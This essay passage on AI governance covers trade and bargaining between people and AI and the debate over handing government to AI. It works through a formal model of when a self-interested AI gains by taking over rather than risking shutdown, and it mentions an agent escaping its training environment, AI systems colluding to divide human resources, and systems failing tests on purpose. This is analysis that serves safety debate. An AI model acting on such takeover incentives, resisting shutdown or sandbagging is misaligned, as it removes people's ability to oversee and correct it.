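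Impatience can mean that no number of trades is enough, although Salib and Goldstein, who leave it out, suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. If each trade is worth *d* times as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, each side would have to value next year at least 80% as much as this year, but with a thousand a day, almost anyone would be patient enough.

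There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In a randomised trial that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In a 1999 review, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914.

Which side depends on the trade also matters. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an online draft, extends the game to a world where AI already helps run supply chains and electricity grids, but people still control the power plants. Peace is worth 3,500 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 3,000 to people and 4,000 to the AI. People would rather keep the peace, but they can see that the AI will attack, so they attack too. Peace becomes possible when the AI also needs people to maintain and expand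 its data centres, which lowers the value of its attack to 3,000 and raises the value of peace to 4,000.

### What people would have to sell

Salib and Goldstein think people might stay useful even to AI systems that were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is the better accountant, but she hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

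Betty still might not earn enough to live on. If software let Alice finish the return in six minutes, doing it herself would cost her only $100, so Betty could charge no more than that. If Betty needed $150 for rent and food, she couldn't live on the work, even though she would still have a comparative advantage in it. Her pay can rise only if the value of Alice's other work grows faster than Alice's speed at tax returns.

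AI systems can copy themselves, so their work would be limited by chips or electricity rather than time. If chips were scarce, an AI system might pay people well to do jobs that would otherwise use chips. But people also use energy, so they would be competing with the AI system if energy were scarce. Salib and Goldstein accept that the system would then do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

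Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. They could still have done some work, but that work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

The theory of comparative advantage also compares trading with not trading, and leaves out taking goods by force. For its first century and a half, the East India Company shipped silver to India to pay for cloth and other goods. In 1765, after winning a war, it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal and began using the revenue to buy cloth there. The weavers were as skilled as before, but the company no longer had to bring anything to exchange for their cloth.

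People who couldn't earn a living might live on what they owned, such as land or shares in AI companies. But many people own very little, and property protects its owner only while someone enforces the owner's rights. Property can even make a weak owner a target. Salib and Goldstein mention that inquisitors in Portugal concentrated on the richest Jewish merchants because those merchants had the most to extort. If AI systems did most of the work of the police and courts, human shareholders would depend on those systems to keep respecting their ownership.

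Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could arrange for resources that AI systems value to be destroyed if those systems took over. This would make seizing resources less attractive than trading for them, but the arrangement would have to survive sabotage by AI systems that might be much cleverer than the people who set it up. It could also destroy the resources by accident.

A weaker party might get better terms by bargaining through a capable AI agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents negotiate the prices of real consumer products, and found that the choice of model significantly affected the deal a user got. But none of these agents could take the goods without paying, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger party that could do so would keep trading.

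### Promises that others can enforce

In 1672 Charles II of England stopped repaying most of his debts to bankers. They couldn't make him pay, and later lenders had good reason to charge more interest or refuse to lend. The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the revolution of 1688 solved this problem by making the Crown's promises credible. Parliament gained firm control of taxes and a say in how the Crown spent them, and from 1701 the king could no longer dismiss judges at will.

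The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to about £17 million in 1697, because people were now willing to lend. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. Accepting limits made the Crown stronger because it could now afford long wars against France.

The Crown kept its promises partly because others could punish it for breaking them. Parliament's side had removed two kings in forty years, and many lenders had friends or seats in Parliament. The constitution may deserve less credit than North and Weingast give it, since Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that British borrowing costs stayed high for decades after 1688 and moved mostly with wars. Either way, a ruler would have had less reason to accept the limits if it needed no loans, and less reason to keep to them if nobody could remove it.

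AI systems might be able to bind themselves without a parliament because, while nobody can read a king's mind, one AI system might be able to inspect another's program. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 online post, describes two AI systems, Alice and Bob, that want the same resource. Each chooses a program to bargain on its behalf and lets the other verify it. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in. Otherwise, it might demand at least half and fight if Bob's program refuses.

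Programs like this can make promises that people can't, but using them can still lead to a fight. If Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob has locked in one for 70%, neither can back down. Alice might refuse to look at Bob's commitments, because Bob gains from making a high demand only if he expects it to influence her. One reader of the post suggested commitments with milder punishments. If both sides demanded 51%, each could destroy a little of what the other received, and they would end up with 47% each instead of fighting.

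The post assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither system has private information. Those assumptions are even less realistic for a deal between an AI system and people. A government has no source code that would prove it will keep its promises, and the next government can repeal them. If the AI system were radically more capable than people, they couldn't check its program either, unless they trusted another AI system to do it for them.

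Credibility also helps an agent make threats. If a system could prove that it would fight if it got less than 95%, the other side would have to choose between accepting 5% and going to war.

### When keeping the peace pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when a self-interested AI system would do better to take over than to cooperate. The system earns a reward of 1 in every period it keeps running, and values each period *d* times as much as the one before. While people are in control, there is a chance *s* in each period that they shut it down for good. Taking over removes this risk, but costs *C* and uses up the first period. The system gains by taking over if

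*C* < *d*/(1 − *d*) − 1/(1 − *d*(1 − *s*)).

The first term is the reward the system can expect after a takeover, and the second is the reward it can expect if it cooperates. If *d* is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1% per period, these are about 99 and 50 periods' reward. The system then does better by taking over if it would lose less than about 49 periods' reward in doing so. If the chance of shutdown is only 0.1%, that threshold falls to about 8. If people would never shut the system down, it does better to cooperate even if it would lose nothing by taking over.

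Saklakov concludes that peace is stable only if a takeover would leave the AI system worse off. Otherwise, people who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first. People could reduce its incentive to take over by credibly promising not to shut it down, but they would then give up one of their main checks on it.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always works. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the system would need at least a 51% chance of success in the first case, and 92% in the second, for a takeover to be worth attempting, even if trying had no other downside. Human defences can therefore help deter a takeover even if they might fail. But as the capability gap grew, the system's chance of success would approach 100% and the other downsides of trying would shrink. Peace would then depend on the system's own values, which Saklakov represents as a very large penalty for harming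 people.

### Coalitions and rival AI systems

Weaker agents can also protect themselves by joining together, as Hobbes expected. In the third century BC, six Chinese states faced Qin, which was stronger than any one of them. They formed several alliances, but Qin bribed or threatened members into leaving. Qi, the easternmost state, stood aside while Qin conquered the other five, and then surrendered in 221 BC.

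As the gap in strength grows, weaker agents need a larger coalition to counter the strong one, and larger coalitions are harder to hold together. Suppose a coalition fails if anyone leaves, and each member independently has a 95% chance of staying. A coalition of six then has a 74% chance of holding together. If the strong agent doubles its strength and the coalition needs twelve members, that chance falls to 54%.

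A coalition of people might be too weak to restrain a superintelligence, but several AI systems could perhaps restrain each other. People would matter most as allies if the systems were closely matched. If two rivals had 46% and 44% of all power and people had the other 10%, either rival would want people on its side. If the rivals had 70% and 20%, people's 10% could not change the result.

The rivals might also agree to divide what people have between themselves. Two systems that could keep a bargain with people could probably keep one with each other, though Saklakov leaves open whether two misaligned systems would make such a deal or compete. Having many systems isn't enough to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies of one system, all with the same aims, may act as a single agent. Systems from different companies would be more independent, but might still have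 similar aims if they had learned from similar data.

One system might also pull ahead. If two systems started with equal computing power, and one doubled its computing power every six months and the other every nine, the first would have four times as much after three years. A cap on the chips or electricity that any one system could use would slow this down, and large data centres are hard to hide, which would make the cap easier to check. But a system could still find more efficient ways to use its computing power, and someone would have to be strong enough to enforce the cap.

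Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights from AI systems for similar reasons. They think a right to self-improvement or unlimited copying could shift the balance of power very quickly, and that a broad right to privacy would let AI systems develop dangerous abilities in secret. So even their proposal depends on people's ability to limit how fast AI systems gain power.

### Limits on the gap itself

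On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed directly limiting the capability gap between AI and people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that AI companies should agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what AI systems do.

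Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended measuring progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss.

Language models have been better than people at predicting text for years, so perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, can't directly show how far AI exceeds people in other ways. It also describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training. Much of a model's skill at solving problems comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's scores barely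 changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models had become much more capable.

Anthropic replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that basing a limit on it has serious drawbacks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures behind this argument. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies towards smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

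A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and estimated that those with the same perplexity improve about half as fast as the best of them, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the result holds for the leading companies, a year's progress would take up to two years under a fixed limit. Ivanov isn't sure it does, and companies that couldn't lower their models' perplexity would presumably put more effort into other ways of improving them.

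Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead restrict how much computing power companies spend on making AI more capable. They expect companies to relabel this work, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Kaplan prefers to measure finished models. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants companies to track general capability, test whether models can evade safety monitors, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies to check the results.

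Companies would also have to keep to any of these limits. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment. Constantin quotes the company's leaders as writing that this came "at a real competitive cost". A shared limit would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, but each company could still gain by secretly crossing it while the others held back. Such violations would be awkward to detect using perplexity, because companies measure it on their own data and in their own units, so they would first have to agree on a common test.

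OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A short commentary by Downes (2026), *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That seems too harsh, since Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But they will have to settle these details while people can still check AI systems' abilities for themselves, because a system far more capable than its testers could fail a test on purpose.

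## Should people hand government to AI that would govern better?

Limits on AI's capability would keep government in human hands for longer, but some people doubt it should stay there. They favour handover, the transfer of high-stakes decisions from people to AI systems, once AI can make those decisions better. Critics call this view "handoverism". In November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly rejected it, but many people who work on AI seem to support it.

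### Trust and decisions

In March 2026 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished between handing over trust and handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put AI systems in a position to seriously harm them and rely on the systems not to. They hand over decisions when AI systems make the choices in practice, even if a person still formally approves those choices.

A programmer who runs AI-written code without reading it closely is trusting the AI not to have hidden a security flaw in it. If the programmer also accepts whatever design the AI suggests, the AI is making the decisions too. Kokotajlo gives a much larger example from a fictional scenario set in 2028, in which a human committee oversees superintelligent systems that negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterpart. The committee could refuse to approve the treaty, but its members have stopped objecting because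 whenever they objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why they were wrong and they came to agree.

People can trust an AI system without letting it make their decisions. If an AI system ran an army's computer networks, the generals might still choose the strategy, but they would have to trust the system not to disable the army. Even well-founded trust isn't a sufficient reason to hand over decisions. A charity's board might be certain that a candidate for chief executive would never deceive it and would leave if dismissed, and still reject the candidate for wanting to take the charity in the wrong direction. Similarly, an AI system that would never seize power could be a poor choice of ruler because it wanted to take the country in the wrong direction.

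What counts as handing over trust is a little unclear, because people already depend on others not to turn on them all at once. A company's employees could ruin it in a day if they all decided to, yet nobody says that its shareholders have handed over trust. The shareholders are fairly safe because thousands of employees with different aims would struggle to coordinate, and the courts would punish them afterwards. Thousands of copies of one AI system might coordinate much more easily.

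Kokotajlo tentatively expects AI companies to trust their systems too early, while the systems might still be dangerous, and to hand decisions over to them too late, when human involvement already mostly causes delay.

### The case for handover

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions, partly because evolution didn't select human beings for goodness. He wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

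Developers can train AI to be compassionate and honest, so Adelstein sees no comparable limit on how virtuous it could become. AI could also become far more intelligent than people, which would help with problems such as dividing resources in space without a wasteful race for them. It could also make decisions faster, which would matter if AI sped up technological progress, because a government might have to respond to a new weapon before human officials had time to read about it.

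Adelstein thinks AI systems are already nicer and more reflective than people. If Claude were coherent enough to be president, Adelstein would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. But how AI systems behave as chatbots is weak evidence of how they would govern, since many politicians were also fair-minded before they had power. A chatbot answering a question about taxes has no donors to please or rivals to beat, so it loses nothing by being fair.

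Adelstein also wants AI rulers to change their values in response to moral arguments. Nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous, such as routinely torturing prisoners, and ours is probably no exception. We might be badly wrong about wild animals, whose suffering hardly any government considers, or about digital minds, meaning AI systems that can have experiences. An AI that locked in today's values would make any such mistakes permanent.

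Adelstein compares three futures to show how much is at stake. In the best one, AI discovers the correct moral values and uses the world's resources accordingly. In the second, AI follows a compromise between the views people would hold after careful reflection. If half of them would want as much total happiness as possible, for instance, that view would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament. In the third, which Adelstein expects if people stay in charge, nobody steers towards any particular values. Adelstein guesses that the second future has less than a tenth of the value of the first, and the third less than a tenth of the value of the second.

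On these guesses, the third future has less than 1% of the value of the first. A handover with a 5% chance of the best future and a 95% chance of an empty universe would be better, on average, than leaving people in charge. Adelstein doesn't recommend anything like this gamble, but the argument depends heavily on guesses that nobody can check and that would support taking it.

Before people handed over most decisions, Adelstein would want AI systems to meet six conditions:

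1. There is strong evidence that they aren't scheming, either because they behave well when they could get away with behaving badly or because researchers can read their motives from their inner workings.
2. They are good at moral philosophy, perhaps in the judgement of professional philosophers, and sometimes reach views that people don't hold.
3. They don't want to lock in their current values.
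4. Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions they would make, which for most decisions means vastly more intelligent than people.
6. They have already done well at smaller jobs, such as running a company, and at advising people on bigger ones.

It may be hard to meet the first and third conditions together in a way that reassures people. They would test an AI's values before the handover, but they would be choosing it partly because its values could change afterwards. It could pass every test honestly and still reach a horrifying conclusion twenty years later. Adelstein relies on the AI's skill at philosophy to prevent this. But people might not be able to tell whether an AI was better at philosophy than they were, a problem Adelstein discussed in an interview with Forethought. If they couldn't, they would also struggle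 to tell a moral discovery from a terrible mistake.

A more cautious plan would let AI advise while people decide. Adelstein objects that a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make him play worse, and that people would ignore the most important advice, just as many people keep eating meat after concluding that it's wrong. The chess comparison works because everyone knows that Carlsen is trying to win. If he might have bet on his opponent, the veto would be worth having, because the beginner could stop him from resigning a winning game, even if they missed subtler mistakes.

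### Government as a service

The blogger Scott Alexander, who is widely read in Silicon Valley, defended handover in October 2026. He treats the state as a service provider that people may automate, as they have automated others. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five ways to do this: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Alexander prefers "God", in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

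Much of what a state does is a service, and an AI that issued passports in a minute instead of six weeks would take nothing away from anyone. But a state also decides which services to provide, who pays for them and what happens to people who refuse. Most people who dislike their state can't switch to another, as customers of an electricity company often can. In his service conception, Joseph Raz also judges an authority by how well it serves people, but he makes an exception where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Alexander's comparison therefore supports automating the civil service more than it supports automating the legislature.

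### Self-determination

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, objects that after a handover people would be kept in comfort but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and at what point most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Someone who builds AI at a leading company told her that permanent rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He thought it would still be much better than everyone dying.

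Individual citizens might hardly notice a complete handover, since each has so little influence on an election. But together they would give up all their power over the government, including the power to remove a bad one. A defender of handover could answer that people wouldn't need to remove a government that was never bad. That assumes they would always agree with the AI about what counts as bad, and Adelstein expects them to disagree with it about things as important as wild animals.

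In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover and that support is even more common inside AI companies. This is one writer's estimate, and she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay. Her figure may also combine people who want AI only to protect people from violence and theft with people who want it to control everything.

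The American public seems much less keen. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 Americans wanted to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about possible futures with AI, and Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, concludes from their answers that Americans don't find Silicon Valley's utopias desirable.

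But someone can want human control of AI in general and still accept an AI that would clearly govern better. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked about something closer to this. They surveyed 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to the public's data. In Europe, 51% were in favour, with support at 66% in Spain but 69% opposed in Britain. In China, 75% supported the idea, while 60% of Americans opposed it. The survey came before ChatGPT, and some people may have been expressing their opinion of politicians more than of AI. The proposal also gave AI only a few seats in a parliament that would still exist.

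Public opinion matters especially to defenders of AI government who want the handover to be voluntary. Imposing a handover on people who rejected it would be a seizure of power, even if the AI then governed well. If an AI had persuaded them to accept it, their agreement would do less to justify the handover.

### Representatives and digital voters

Adelstein thinks that people already hand most political decisions to elected representatives, and that wise AI systems could be even better representatives. These systems could also hold office in the ordinary way, as a "President Claude" would.

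If President Claude had to win an election every four years, governed under a constitution that the courts enforced, and left office when it lost, the system would be quite close to representative democracy, although a president far more persuasive than its opponents might never lose. Adelstein envisions a more permanent arrangement in which AI systems eventually make nearly every important decision. Voters can tolerate representatives who know more than they do because they can remove the ones who govern badly. Without that power, the comparison with representative democracy supports handing government to AI about as well as it supports electing a king for life.

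Under Adelstein's favoured route, people would keep elections but give political rights, including the vote, to digital minds, which could become numerous enough to make almost all the decisions. If a country had 200 million human voters and 1 million digital ones, and the number of digital voters doubled every year, they would be a majority within eight years. Elections could still remove the country's rulers, but human voters could no longer do so on their own.

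Adelstein answers that refusing digital minds a vote would disenfranchise far more beings than handover would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. Adelstein thinks that even if this figure is far too high, handover would benefit billions of digital minds, on average, for every human who lost a say.

If such minds existed in great numbers and could suffer, a small human minority would have trouble justifying permanent rule over them, and Adelstein is right to worry about it. But they will exist only if someone creates them, and choosing not to create a being doesn't disenfranchise it. People could create few of them, or protect them by law before giving them a majority of the votes, much as the law protects children who can't vote. Copying could also undermine "one person, one vote", which is fair partly because no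 party can manufacture voters. Whoever owned the computers might be able to make a million supporters overnight.

As a compromise, Adelstein suggests that people could keep the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Few people have plans for distant galaxies, so most would get nearly everything they wanted. But they would keep the solar system only as long as the AI systems that controlled everything else respected the deal.

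### Taking government back

Adelstein would like an early handover to be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. But he doesn't think irreversibility is a special objection to handover, because leaving people in charge can also have irreversible results. People have kept harmful institutions going for centuries, and he sees no obvious reason why it is safer to keep humans in power with the option of handing over to AI later than to give AI power that humans might later take back.

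People who keep power this year can still give it to an AI next year, but if they give it away now, they can get it back only if the AI returns it willingly or they can force it to. They couldn't force a superintelligence, so they would depend on its goodwill, and they would be most likely to want power back when they had begun to doubt that goodwill.

This is a reason to wait, but waiting can also do harm. Suppose ten more years of human government would lose 2% of everything at stake. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the AI has a flaw that would ruin everything, and that ten years of study would uncover half of such flaws. Waiting would then prevent an average loss of 2.5% and cause a loss of 2%, so it would be worthwhile. If the chance of such a flaw were only 3%, waiting would prevent an average loss of 1.5%, and it would be better to hand over now. Kokotajlo imagines a race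 to superintelligence that is close to starting a world war. Waiting could then be so dangerous that people would do better to rely even on AI systems they had doubts about.

People would also have to remember how to govern. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover a plane in trouble. Officials who only reviewed an AI's proposals might lose their skills too, since people learn to judge difficult work largely by doing it. Nobody would notice the loss while the AI was governing well. A country could prevent this by leaving some cities or departments entirely to people, but the people who lived there would be governed less well, and the better the AI was, the more they would lose.

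Adelstein and his interviewer at Forethought discussed whether people should instead "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did, and make the handover permanent. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him up and ignore his orders until the ship had passed. His restraint was temporary, unlike the handover they discussed. It was also his own plan, whereas Adelstein values AI rulers partly because they would do what people, left to themselves, would refuse to do.

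### Consent for people not yet born

In 1660, after a ruinous war with Sweden, an assembly of Denmark's nobles, clergy and townspeople made the monarchy hereditary and let King Frederick III settle the new constitution. The nobles agreed only under pressure, while guards kept the gates of Copenhagen shut. Frederick took absolute power, and a law of 1665 forbade his heirs to give up any of it. His heirs kept that power until 1848, more than a century after the last of the people who had agreed to it died.

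Even a unanimous handover would leave later generations in this position. John Locke argued in 1689 that parents can't bind their children by contract. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and proposed that every law should expire after that long.

Adelstein points out that each generation already hands society to the next without knowing what values its successors will have, and hardly anyone wants to stop this by locking in current values. That seems right, but it is a better argument against lock-in than for handing government to AI. When children take over from their parents, every generation gets a turn at governing, whereas after a handover to AI the next generation of people wouldn't get one.

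All constitutions bind people who never agreed to them. Americans still live under one written in 1787, but they have amended it 27 times and could replace it. If later generations could really vote to end government by AI, handing power to it would be hardly more objectionable than keeping an old constitution. The objection that those generations never consented therefore depends largely on whether the handover can be reversed.

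Refusing to hand government to AI also affects people who aren't born yet. If human governments blundered into a nuclear war that AI would have prevented, the survivors' grandchildren would have good reason to complain. But if civilisation survived, they could still choose to hand over government themselves.

A country could follow Jefferson and let an AI's mandate expire every 19 years unless a majority renewed it. By the second vote, though, most younger voters would have gone to schools the AI ran, and few people under forty would remember any other kind of government.

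### Anthropic's denial

The news site Axios reported on November 25, 2026 that some of Anthropic's employees expected humanity to eventually hand decision-making authority to superintelligent AI, and thought that in certain circumstances it should (summarised in Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote in a post that people should never give up legitimate government or self-determination for greater efficiency or security (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared handover to autocracy, which he said wouldn't be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently.

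Amodei also distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is reasonable for a single task but becomes less clear as tasks add up. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). If AI drafted a government's laws, forecast their effects and briefed the ministers who voted on them, each job would be a single task, but the ministers might have little left to decide. Kokotajlo would call this a handover of decisions, even if nobody had announced it.

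In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Castro reports Amodei's concern that AI could otherwise advance faster than people can control or adapt to it.

Connor Williams doesn't believe the denial. He thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have endorsed it much more explicitly. He adds that handover is a mainstream view in effective altruism, which has a lot of influence at the company. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) mentions an old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit and described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

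The opinions of Amodei's colleagues are better evidence about the company than about him. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the denial with Amodei's earlier public statements and finds it consistent with them. The closest thing to a contradiction he found was a company slide from 2023, which he doubts had full corporate approval. But even if Amodei is sincere, he could still be building something that nobody will be able to control.

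### Not building it

Mowshowitz thinks most leaders of AI companies know that people don't want handover, but have no better plan for a world with superintelligence. As far as he can tell, every suggested alternative is either worse than handover or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence.

Mowshowitz considers an alternative from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by monitoring AI systems closely. Aligned systems would also have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks this plan will fail at the current rate of progress. It would need a cap on that rate, and Mowshowitz notes that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI's proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities have much the same problem.

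Mowshowitz also quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as "roon", who argues that betting on AI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success in recent decades. Roon says that organisations, whatever their original goals, end up working to bring about more powerful AI and giving more of themselves to it. If so, refusing to hand over control isn't enough, because people who hand over more will keep outcompeting those who hand over less.

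The same pressure makes it hard not to build superintelligence. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible as well as undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. An agreement to stop would face a commitment problem, since each company and country could gain by secretly continuing. By Mowshowitz's own standard, the plan not to build superintelligence might therefore be unstable too.

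However, such an agreement would be between people. Governments have roughly similar abilities, can inspect each other's data centres and can punish violations, and they have kept some agreements of this kind for decades. Since the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970, most countries that could have built such weapons haven't, although a few have. An agreement with a superintelligence would have to last even though people couldn't check whether the superintelligence was complying or punish it if it wasn't.

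People could also choose not to build superintelligence for twenty years, use the time to study alignment, and then choose again. Amodei would reply that waiting is safe only if everyone else who could build it waits too.

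## How does rule by the most capable concentrate power?

People can own, buy and copy AI capability, which they could not have done with the wisdom of Plato's philosophers, who needed decades of education before they could govern. A trained model is a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run thousands of copies of it or let each copy work longer on a hard problem. A company or government can therefore get more capability by spending more on chips and electricity.

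If capability gave a right to rule, the right would in practice belong to whoever controlled the strongest AI system, as long as AI systems do what their owners want. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI companies have stayed within a few months of each other. The right might therefore pass from one chief executive to another several times a year. A thief who copied the strongest model and had enough chips to run it would also acquire the right. Someone could reply that the right belongs to the machine and not to its owner, but this makes no difference to anyone else if the machine obeys its owner.

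The owner would also be in the best position to judge who was most capable. AI companies test their models before anyone else sees them, choose many of the tests, and keep some models to themselves. If the strongest system were far enough ahead, outsiders would need its help to assess it. Colonial governments also judged their own superiority, but their subjects could argue back on roughly equal terms.

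Ruling would make the most capable agent even more capable. A government with the strongest AI system could spend taxes on more chips and stop its rivals from buying any. It would probably remain the most capable, and so keep its right to rule by the same standard that gave it that right. Power would become concentrated in very few agents, who could decide matters for everyone else without effective checks.

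Power is unequal but fairly spread out. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Cotra worries that this could change quickly if AI sped up its own development. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

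### A 23% chance

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an essay published under the name nonplus in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought the first 80% likely, and the second 60% likely if the first happened, would put the chance of reaching this outcome through aligned superintelligence at about 11%, and would also have to worry about misaligned AI.

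Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8 of the 23 percentage points. nonplus thinks this is mainly because officials in the company's own government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

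Eight points is still about a third of the total, and the explanation depends on officials noticing the danger in time. A company could keep its strongest model secret. Cotra expects governments to rely increasingly on AI to protect them from other AI, so officials might have to ask a company's own systems whether the company was dangerous. Even if officials noticed, a president who took over those systems could misuse them.

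The estimate combines gut judgements with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut judgements, so nonplus gives wide ranges. Breaking a guess into parts can expose mistakes, but it can also compound them. A plan with four steps, each 70% likely to succeed, has a 24% chance of working. If each step is 60% likely, the chance falls to 13%, and at 80% it rises to 41%. The essay is therefore more useful for comparing the routes than for deciding whether the total is 23% or 10%.

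The limit of 25 people is also somewhat arbitrary, since a ruling party of 300 could leave everyone else just as powerless. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets no numerical limit. Its criterion is whether AI lets a single actor or small group severely disempower most people in a way that becomes entrenched.

### Ruling without other people's help

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. But the KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even an established dictatorship needs many people to help it. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants to watch a population of about 16 million.

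In *AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this help. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

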